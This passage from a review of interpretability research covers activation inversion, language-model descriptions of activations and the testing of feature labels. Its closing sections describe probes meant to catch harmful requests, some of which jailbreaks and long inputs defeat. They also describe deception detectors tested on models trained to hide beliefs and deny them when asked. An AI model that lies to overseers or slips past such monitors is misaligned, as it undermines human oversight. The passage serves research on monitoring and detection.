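Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, address the other half of the problem. They argue that the information in an activation vector consists of what all the inputs that produce it have in common. Exact matches are rare, so they allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $f(x)$ is the activation vector that input $x$ produces at some place in the model, and $z$ is the vector under study, its $\varepsilon$-preimage is

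$$B_\varepsilon(z)=\{x : D(f(x),z)\le\varepsilon\},$$

where $D$ is a distance, usually $\|f(x)-z\|/\|z\|$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Instead of searching for these inputs one at a time, Huang and colleagues train a second language model, the decoder, to write the input that produced a given activation vector. Given a new vector, the decoder writes many candidate inputs. It would tend to reproduce the original, so they make its choices more random and add noise to the vector. They then run every candidate through the model under study and measure its distance from $z$. Each candidate has to pass this check, so a bad decoder can't put a false member into the set.

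The check can't show whether the samples are complete. If the decoder never generates some kind of input that belongs to the set, the samples will share a property that the activation doesn't require, and a reader will overestimate what the activation encodes. Training discourages such gaps, since the decoder does badly on any kind of training input it neglects. In one case study, Huang and colleagues listed inputs exhaustively to test for gaps. They also wrote inputs that contradicted their interpretations, and all of these fell outside the set. Such tests are feasible for short, artificial inputs but much harder for ordinary prose.

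The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also partly a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues adjusted it until the samples showed a coherent concept, so that coherence is weaker evidence than it looks. Their separate causal experiments are stronger evidence.

### A letter that drops out

Their simplest case is a small model with two layers that counts letters. Its input looks like

`vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:`

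and the correct continuation is 8, because the letter after the bar, v, occurs eight times before it. The model answers correctly 99.5% of the time.

In one input, the letter to be counted is g, which occurs three times. Huang and colleagues first examined the vector at the position of the g after the bar, partway through the first layer. Every sample within the tolerance also had g as the letter to be counted. The vector determined the count less precisely, since some inputs with four g's were as close as inputs with three. The rest of the first layer moved the vectors for different counts further apart, so that only inputs with exactly three g's remained within the tolerance.

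The second layer copies information from that position to the colon, where the model has to produce its answer. At the colon, the samples still had a count of three, but they asked about c, m and other letters as well as g. Changing the letter left the whole vector at the colon almost the same, which is an invariance in the strict sense. That vector retained little information about the letter, which was still present at the earlier position.

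To test this account, the researchers replaced individual activations with those from an input that differed in one character. Replacing just the count at the earlier position, or just its copy at the colon, changed the answer. Replacing the copy after the count had almost no further effect. The answer therefore depends on this path, as the samples suggested.

### Names and sums

Huang and colleagues next applied the method to GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that 26 attention heads, the components that move information between positions, together produce this behaviour, and had designed experiments to work out each head's role. For one head that copies the correct name, the same person received the object in all the sampled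 sentences, while the rest of the sentence varied. The samples agreed with the earlier interpretation for 23 of the 26 heads, and nobody had to guess in advance what information a head might carry.

The third case is a small model that adds three-digit numbers. To predict the first digit of the answer, three of its heads collect the hundreds digits, and a fourth collects the tens digits. Swapping digits between the two numbers hardly changes these activations, as one would hope for addition. After the model combines the heads' outputs, the remaining information about the tens digits is mostly whether they add up to ten or more.

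The samples also revealed an invariance that few people would have thought to test. A vector for the digits 2 and 5 specified those digits, and the vectors for other pairs that add up to 7 were far from it. But when two digits added up to 9, the samples included 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 8 and 1, and 5 and 4. The model treated pairs as interchangeable only for this sum, which is a special case because a carry from the ones column then passes through the tens column and changes the hundreds. The model did not consistently bring in the ones digits it needed for such cases, which accounted for all its mistakes on the first digit.

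### From a whole vector to one feature

All these results concern whole activation vectors. In the addition model, a matching input has to reproduce 32 numbers within the tolerance. A feature's activation is a single number, so far more inputs give it a particular value. A sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on nearly all text, so its level set at zero is uninformative. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, for example, is inactive on most text.

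Samples from a whole vector's preimage don't give a fair picture of one feature's invariances either. They share everything else that the vector encodes, so they cover only a small corner of the feature's level set and make the feature look more selective than it is. Weak features have the opposite problem. If $\phi$ is a feature's direction, with length 1, then a sample with $\|h(x)-z\|\le0.1\|z\|$ satisfies only

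$$|\phi^\top h(x)-\phi^\top z|\le 0.1\,\|z\| .$$

For a vector of length 100, a feature whose projection is 8 could disappear completely from a sample that passes the check.

Adapting the method to one feature would mean giving the decoder a feature and a target value $c$ instead of a vector, and checking that $|f(x)-c|$ is small for each sample. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance treats all dimensions of a vector alike, and this change would remove that difficulty. But completeness would become a much bigger concern, because the samples would differ in almost everything, and a few dozen might show the most common reason for the activation and miss the others. If 1% of the set were text of an unrelated kind, 50 random samples would contain none of it about 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work apply their method to parts of a vector. The largest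 model they studied had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Activations put into words

Reading samples and working out what they share takes time, and several research groups have trained language models to describe activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short text $t$. The reconstructor receives only the text and produces a vector $R(t)$. Training reduces

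$$\|h-R(t)\|^2 ,$$

so a text is good if it lets the reconstructor recover the vector. The researchers applied this to three of Anthropic's Claude models, and the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation between activation vectors.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and early runs that began from untrained copies of the model sometimes ended in garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which saw only the input and imagined what a language model would be tracking at that point. They also penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. The summaries already gave 30 to 40%, so text modelled on descriptions of the input was enough to reach roughly half of the final figure.

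The method has produced useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the method's texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but not the answer. In another case, the text for the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

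The texts also contain many false details. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and the rate of false claims hardly changed during training. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming them by other means.

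*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a related method, describes a single sparse-autoencoder feature from its direction in the model, without any examples of text that activates it. The method can't use the feature's level sets, so its description still needs the same tests as an automatic label.

### What an activation distinguishes and what the input said

A description of an activation should apply to the inputs that produce it and not to others. If the counting model's activation at the colon doesn't encode which letter was counted, a correct description gives the count and leaves out the letter. The description "the letter g occurs three times" would be true of the input but would wrongly imply that the activation distinguishes g from other letters.

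Most tests of these methods can't detect that mistake, because their questions are about the input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared two earlier verbalization methods with a baseline. The methods had to, for example, name a country's currency given an activation from text about the country. The baseline was given the text instead. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as the better of the two methods, and with a second model it did better than both. Answering such questions therefore doesn't require information from the model's internal state beyond what the text contained.

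Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as the better method on most tasks. When they arranged for the describing model to know facts that the studied model did not, it often answered from its own knowledge, whereas an auditor needs to learn what the studied model knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their tests too, but they used the tests to compare stages of training, where this matters less.

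*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a simple control that scores a fixed list of candidate concepts against an activation, then swaps in a different activation and checks whether the ranking changes. This would detect a method that ignores the activation, but not one that uses the activation only to recover the input.

Other researchers treat recovering the input as the goal. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from one activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, their best version scored 0.63 out of 1 on questions about the gist, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method, and invented fewer details. But they train the method to reproduce the names and numbers in the source. If an activation has lost a name, a faithful account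 would leave it out, but this training rewards guessing it correctly. Unlike a set of checked samples, a single reconstruction also can't show which of its details were arbitrary.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested more directly whether the texts separate true claims from false ones. The experiment used a published natural language autoencoder for an open model with 7 billion parameters. Another model made one claim in each text false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright", and the reconstructor was run on both versions to see which gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The original text gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with texts about other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with the versions containing one false claim (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). The false versions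 moved the reconstruction an average of 0.06° further from the real activation, while a light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78° further.

Denamganaï attributes this to the training objective, which doesn't require a text to rule anything out. The experiment can't exclude another explanation, which is that the activation itself may hardly distinguish trademarks from copyright. In that case, the judge is right to treat the two texts alike, and the original text is too specific. Changing the word in the conversation and measuring whether the activation changes would separate the two explanations. InversionView makes this check on every sample.

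*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly. Its most important example is whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found texts suggesting such suspicion in evaluations where the model had not mentioned it. Such texts were less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and normal use, but object that a state that tracks artificial wording or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. The disagreement is about an invariance, because of these two kinds of state, only one that represents suspicion should survive a change of formatting.

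A newer approach describes the difference between two activations instead of a single activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, and had a verbalizer describe the result. The text revealed the word for most of the models they tested. Subtraction removes much of what the two activations share, including the content of the input, so the text is more likely to describe how they differ. Each description still covers only one pair of activations and does not show which other changes to the input would have made no difference.

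## Tests of language-model features on text with the same meaning

Most people who look up a sparse-autoencoder feature see a short label, such as "political leaders", which a language model wrote after reading text that activates the feature. This label implies that the feature will be active on any text about political leaders, whatever the wording or language. Researchers can test this invariance by rewriting a text without changing its meaning and checking whether the feature is still active, which is simpler than optimizing prompts or sampling preimages.

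### Automatic labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline that writes and tests such labels. They recorded feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they prompted the language model Llama 3.1 70B with 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their activations listed, and the model wrote a short description of the pattern. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

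Two tests scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict the feature's activations. In *detection*, the model reads the label and several excerpts, and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees excerpts with some words marked, and decides whether those words activate the feature. For each feature, the tests used 100 excerpts that activate it, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 that do not. Guessing scores about 0.5.

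For more than 500 features, researchers compared labels written from the top-activating examples with labels written from examples across the whole activation range. The whole-range labels did better on average in both tests. Labels from the top examples were better at ruling out text that doesn't activate the feature, but they missed more of the text that does, especially where the activation was weak.

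For example, one feature's top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, which scored 0.74 on detection. Half of the test excerpts activate the feature, so a label with no false alarms would score 0.74 by covering only 48% of the activating excerpts. The whole-range label also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*, and it scored 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to spelling, so it can stay active when the meaning changes completely, which the top examples did not reveal.

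For another feature, the top examples worked better. The labelling model used them to produce a clear label about food, eating and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Its label from examples across the whole range was about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.54. A wider range of examples contains more information about which input changes barely affect a feature, but it can also make the pattern harder to find.

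### How stable the scores are

Scores for single features, like these four, may not be repeatable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The correlation is 1 if every feature keeps its score and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. The table gives the results for the models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

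| What changed between scorings | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example texts | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Collection the texts came from | 0.15 and 0.41 | 0.08 and 0.02 |
| Language model that wrote the label | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

Rewording a label without changing its meaning should not affect its score, and it mostly didn't affect detection scores. But drawing a new random set of examples changed detection scores so much that the ten best-scoring features from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The type of sparse autoencoder accounted for at most 11% of the variation in any score.

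Averages varied much less, with the mean detection score for Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. The advantage of whole-range labels, averaged over 500 features, is therefore more trustworthy than the scores for the buffer and food features. Scores may also be more stable in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, because it drew examples from 10 million tokens, while van der Ben and colleagues used about 320,000 per collection. They also used a single scoring model and studied one layer in each language model.

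### Several descriptions for one feature

A single label can fail because the feature responds to several unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method, PRISM, that gives each feature five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a feature's activations. It sorts them into five groups by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. A language model then describes each group. If the five descriptions are alike, the feature probably represents one thing.

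Researchers on an earlier project had called one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to a single concept. PRISM gave the same neuron very different descriptions, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

The researchers generated text to match each description and scored the description by how reliably this text activated the feature more strongly than ordinary text did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of a feature's five descriptions averaged 0.85. The best of five descriptions taken from other features averaged 0.65, because picking the best of five favours lucky matches. The average over all five was 0.65 for the feature's own descriptions and 0.52 for those from other features. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but a typical description only weakly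 predicts what activates its feature.

PRISM still samples only the top 1% of activations. It also groups texts by meaning, which suits some features better than others. If a feature responds to a string of letters, PRISM could return several topics that have only the spelling in common, and it has no step to check for shared spelling.

### Whether a feature is active on similar text

If a feature labelled "watermelon" is inactive on a text about watermelons, either the label is wrong or the feature responds to only some of the texts it appears to represent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these possibilities in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by testing features without using their labels. They define *feature sensitivity* as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

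For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text. They took the ten most activating examples and drew five more at random, favouring stronger activations. Each example contained the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples and wrote ten new texts, and the feature's sensitivity is the fraction of these that activated it. The model was told to keep whatever the examples had in common and vary only what differed among them. This makes the test lenient, because it covers only changes that the feature already tolerates among its own examples. When the researchers added an automatic label to the instructions in early trials, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

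The tested features came from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 randomly chosen features, 2,061 met the conditions for testing, and most of these were highly sensitive. But among the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a high label score is weak evidence that a feature is sensitive.

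Some of the 82 features are probably borderline, because each was tested on only ten texts, and a feature that is active on 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. Chance can't plausibly explain the eight well-labelled features that were active on none of their texts. For three of those eight, however, the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so the lack of preceding context may be the cause.

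The new texts might also have failed to activate the features because they were poor imitations. Annotators checked this by rating how closely 102 texts resembled a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the 24 real activating texts as indistinguishable. All 16 texts written for other features got one of the two lowest ratings. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference between generated and real texts, but poor imitation can't explain most of the failures.

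A feature might also respond consistently, but to something narrower than the annotators noticed. A person who relied on the label or the examples would then make the wrong prediction.

### Features that the test left out

The 2,061 features are not a representative sample of the 10,000. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens. They also excluded features that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their own examples after those examples were shortened. Without this second filter, a feature that needs a long passage would have seemed insensitive only because the new texts were short.

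This is a sensible precaution, but it greatly affects the results. Across 112 smaller sparse autoencoders, it removed 36% of features on average and raised mean sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Among the larger ones, it removed 51% of features from those with about 65,000 features and 79% from those with about a million. The published figures therefore describe common features that respond to a few nearby words, and we know much less about features that depend on a whole conversation.

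Among the features that remained, average sensitivity fell as the sparse autoencoder grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often features are active and when they changed the 90% cutoff. It also appeared in all seven types of sparse autoencoder they tested. A larger sparse autoencoder can represent more specific properties, but its features are less reliably active on texts that seem to fit them. However, these averages include only features that passed the filter, which removed far more features from the largest sparse autoencoders.

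### A miss without lost information

One cause of low sensitivity comes from how sparse autoencoders are trained. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call it *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption*. It occurs when one property implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S.

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" as a direction $p$ and the rest of what it knows about "short" as a direction $c$. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. On the token "short", the sparse autoencoder has to reproduce $p+c$. It can do so with one feature for each direction, each with an activation of 1, so the activations add up to 2. Or it can give the "short" feature the combined direction

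$$\frac{p+c}{\sqrt2},$$

with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, and leave the "starts with S" feature at zero. Both solutions reproduce the vector exactly, but training favours a smaller total, so it favours the second. The general feature then has a gap wherever a more specific feature takes over.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial properties. When the properties occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder learned one feature for each. When one property occurred only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general property was inactive whenever the specific property was present.

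The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature's did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of the feature's direction before removing the feature. The model therefore still had and used the information that "short" starts with S, although the feature that seemed to represent it was inactive.

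All of the several hundred sparse autoencoders tested showed absorption, and adjusting their size or sparsity did not eliminate it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, describes a partial form in which the general feature stays weakly active while other features compensate. The general feature would then pass a test that checks only whether it is active, even though its activation has changed a lot.

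An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has failed to recognize something. A better check is to train a simple classifier on the whole activation vector, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters. No sparse autoencoder they tested had features that matched these classifiers. But anyone who monitors only a single feature still gets no signal when it is inactive, even if the information is elsewhere in the activations. Absorption might also explain part of why sensitivity declines as sparse autoencoders get larger, since larger ones have more specific features that can activate in place of general ones. Tian and colleagues mention absorption as a special case of low sensitivity but did not measure how much of the low sensitivity it explains.

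### The same sentence in two alphabets

People can always dispute whether test texts written by a language model are similar enough. Serbian allows a stricter comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence have the same words, grammar and meaning, so changing the alphabet can't affect a feature that responds only to meaning. Both versions are also normal Serbian, whereas text in most other languages would be unusual input for a model if it were written in an unfamiliar alphabet.

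Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used text with the same meaning to test labels on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features. The experiment started with 300 professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, as an original and as a paraphrase. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected the 4% of English ones and 29% of Serbian ones that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

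Karne ran the sentences through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features were active on the last token. The test included a feature only if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of the same sentence. The two differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that is active on both probably responds to something in the content. Karne also excluded features whose labels were about things like punctuation or a particular language rather than content. The miss rate is the share of cases in which one of the remaining features was inactive on another version of the sentence.

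| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses relative to Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed 30.1% of Serbian versions on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They also missed Cyrillic versions 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The labels did not indicate either difference. The features were still sensitive to meaning, since they were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences at that layer. The smaller Gemma models, with 12 billion and 1 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern, with Cyrillic-to-Latin ratios of 1.33 and 1.18 in the deepest layer tested, although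 the lower end of the interval for the smallest model was 1.

Every feature was selected because it was active on both an English and a Russian version of the sentence, so the test favoured those languages. Karne therefore treats the gap between them and Serbian as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used to select features. The selection also excluded features that are active only on English text, so someone who picks a content label at random from the website could find worse failures than these.

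The transliteration is exact for a reader, but the model receives different tokens. The Cyrillic version of a sentence has about 15% more tokens than the Latin version. This difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the active features of the two versions overlapped, so sentence length is unlikely to be the main cause. The model may still process the Cyrillic tokens less well because they are less familiar. Karne suggests that the amount of training text matters. English makes up over 40% of web pages, Russian 6 to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. Serbian is also more often written in the Latin alphabet online. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the experiment did not vary the training data.

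A miss doesn't always mean that a feature failed to detect the concept in its label. Karne examined by hand 60 cases in which a feature was inactive on a Serbian sentence. The label at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "mice" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about diabetic mice, which is a clear failure. But a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason that its label doesn't mention.

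In such cases the feature has responded inconsistently to the same sentence, but it has not failed to detect its labelled concept. The miss rates therefore measure the consistency of features better than the accuracy of labels. They can't be corrected by taking 58% of each, because Karne did not examine the English misses in the same way. Absorption is also possible. Karne notes that a more general feature may be active when the expected one isn't, but the experiment did not look for one.

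### Changes that nobody thought to test

Like the shifts and rotations applied to images, tests with rewritten text can show that a feature lacks an expected invariance but can't reveal an unexpected one. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found a feature in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "references to coffee" that also activates on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Texts about coffee nearly always contain the word, so this feature could get a perfect sensitivity score on English text. Another feature, whose label is about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also activates on a camera's exposure setting.

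These features still respond when the meaning changes, as long as the word or part of it stays the same, whereas a paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the words. The model also seems to use the coffee feature in this broader way. When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so we can't tell how common such features are. They also found a coffee feature in an earlier layer that fits its label much better. It activates on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and its activation is stronger the more closely a sentence relates to coffee. However, it doesn't activate on some specialist terms, such as "ristretto".

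Random text is unlikely to expose a misleading label, because it rarely contains a near match such as "coffin". Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for harder test cases among texts that activate features with similar directions. Sampling a feature's weaker activations can also help, as it did when *Buffy* appeared among the examples for the buffer feature.

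## Features used to detect harmful requests, deception and hidden triggers

A coffee feature that also activates on "coffin" does little harm, but the same kind of mistake matters much more if a company uses a feature to block harmful requests or an auditor uses one to decide whether a model is lying. Anyone who relies on a feature as a detector needs to know what else activates it, what it misses and whether the model uses it.

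Top-activating examples and optimized prompts mainly help find unexpected activations, because they can include inputs that nobody thought of. Invariance tests help find misses, such as a harmful request that no longer activates the feature after translation. Neither method shows whether the model uses the feature.

Some invariances make a detector worse. A deception detector should be invariant to changes in wording or language, but it should distinguish a lie by the model itself from a story about a liar.

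### Two features with the same top examples

Suppose one feature is active on 99% of harmful requests and another on only 50%, because the second responds only to English and half the requests are in other languages. If both respond most strongly to blatant requests in English, their top 20 examples can be identical. A language model that writes labels from these examples would give both features the same label.

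Twenty new requests in the same mix of languages would easily distinguish the two. The English-only feature would be active on about ten of them, and its chance of being active on all 20 is about one in a million, compared with 82% for the broader feature. But if the tester wrote the new requests by rewording the top examples in English, both features would probably pass. Stricter standards also require more tests. For example, to conclude with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of harmful requests, a tester needs about 300 requests without a miss, since $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$.

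False alarms can be just as hard to see. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the broader feature is also active on 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. Yet the 20 requests that activate it most strongly could all be harmful. To find the false alarms, someone has to look at ordinary requests that weakly activate the feature.

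### Harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse-autoencoder features with *linear probes* as detectors of harmful requests. A linear probe also reads a single direction $w$ in a model's activations, with the score $w^\top h(x)$, but researchers learn $w$ from labelled examples. The team expected sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe can use any direction and so might rely on accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data.

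The researchers trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to stop the model from refusing, such as a role-play. Other prompts kept the harmful text but made the request harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A good detector has to stay active when a jailbreak is added and become inactive when the request is made harmless, so the experiment tested for both wanted and unwanted invariance. The test prompts used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did not appear in training, such as repeating the text in capitals.

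The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single sparse-autoencoder feature could not fully separate harmful from harmless prompts, even on the training prompts. Combinations of up to about 20 features could, but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts.

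Part of the reason is that the sparse autoencoder lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, its performance was only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039.

Even the linear probe's score doesn't guarantee few false alarms. A probe can have an AUROC of 0.999 when one harmless request in 1,000 scores higher than every harmful one. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, such a probe couldn't catch any of them without also flagging about 1,000 harmless requests per million, ten times the number of harmful ones.

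The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether sparse autoencoders decompose activations well. He argued that even with a perfect decomposition into readable concepts, a detector built from a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task, and that the size of the gap suggests the autoencoders did not find the right concepts. He added that other failures had also lowered his opinion of them. Both researchers' points are compatible with the narrower conclusion that no single feature with a suitable label was a good substitute for a trained probe.

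The labelled training data probably explain much of the probe's advantage. They specify which changes should leave the score high and which should lower it, much as a description by invariances and selectivity does. A sparse autoencoder is trained without this information.

Readable features were still useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful from the harmless training prompts seemed to respond to question marks. This led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts included questions, and they removed this difference. The fix also benefited the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect punctuation.

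Later work with a deployed model found more changes that make probes fail. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's attempts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. But probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones, and getting similar results by training on long inputs took more than ten times the resources. Invariance to length is easy to overlook, because a harmful request is just as harmful at the end of a long document. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns also remained partly unsolved.

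### Deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe, which *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and retests. Its training data are simple factual statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two conditions using the activations on a few tokens of each statement. To classify a new response, it averages its score over the response's tokens and compares the average with a threshold, which researchers set so that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed it.

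Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

They also asked whether the responses used to test such detectors were lies. A lie requires the model to believe the opposite of what it states. A model told to play a character may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs, and a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it or repeat it automatically. If a test counts all these cases as lies, it rewards a probe for failing to distinguish role-play from lying, which is an unwanted invariance.

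Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models to hide something and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One model's hidden belief, for example, was that its user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers compared how well the detectors worked on these models and on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

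| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance on the trained lies, although it scored a random lie above a random honest answer about three times in four (an AUROC of 0.75). Its threshold, set on ordinary responses, was probably badly placed for these models. A better threshold would help, but the probe would still make many errors. A language model that read the written reasoning had a higher balanced accuracy, 0.82, but the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to select the lies.

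One response to these failures is to train on more varied lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception. The probe trained for a given type ranked among the top three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Some types, such as hoaxes and forgery, were easy for many probes to detect, so the probes may partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

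Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, instead trained general probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model states something it should know to be false. Performance on a separate test with AI agents improved with more training data and had not levelled off at the full training set. Some of the probes read activations from several layers and many tokens at once.

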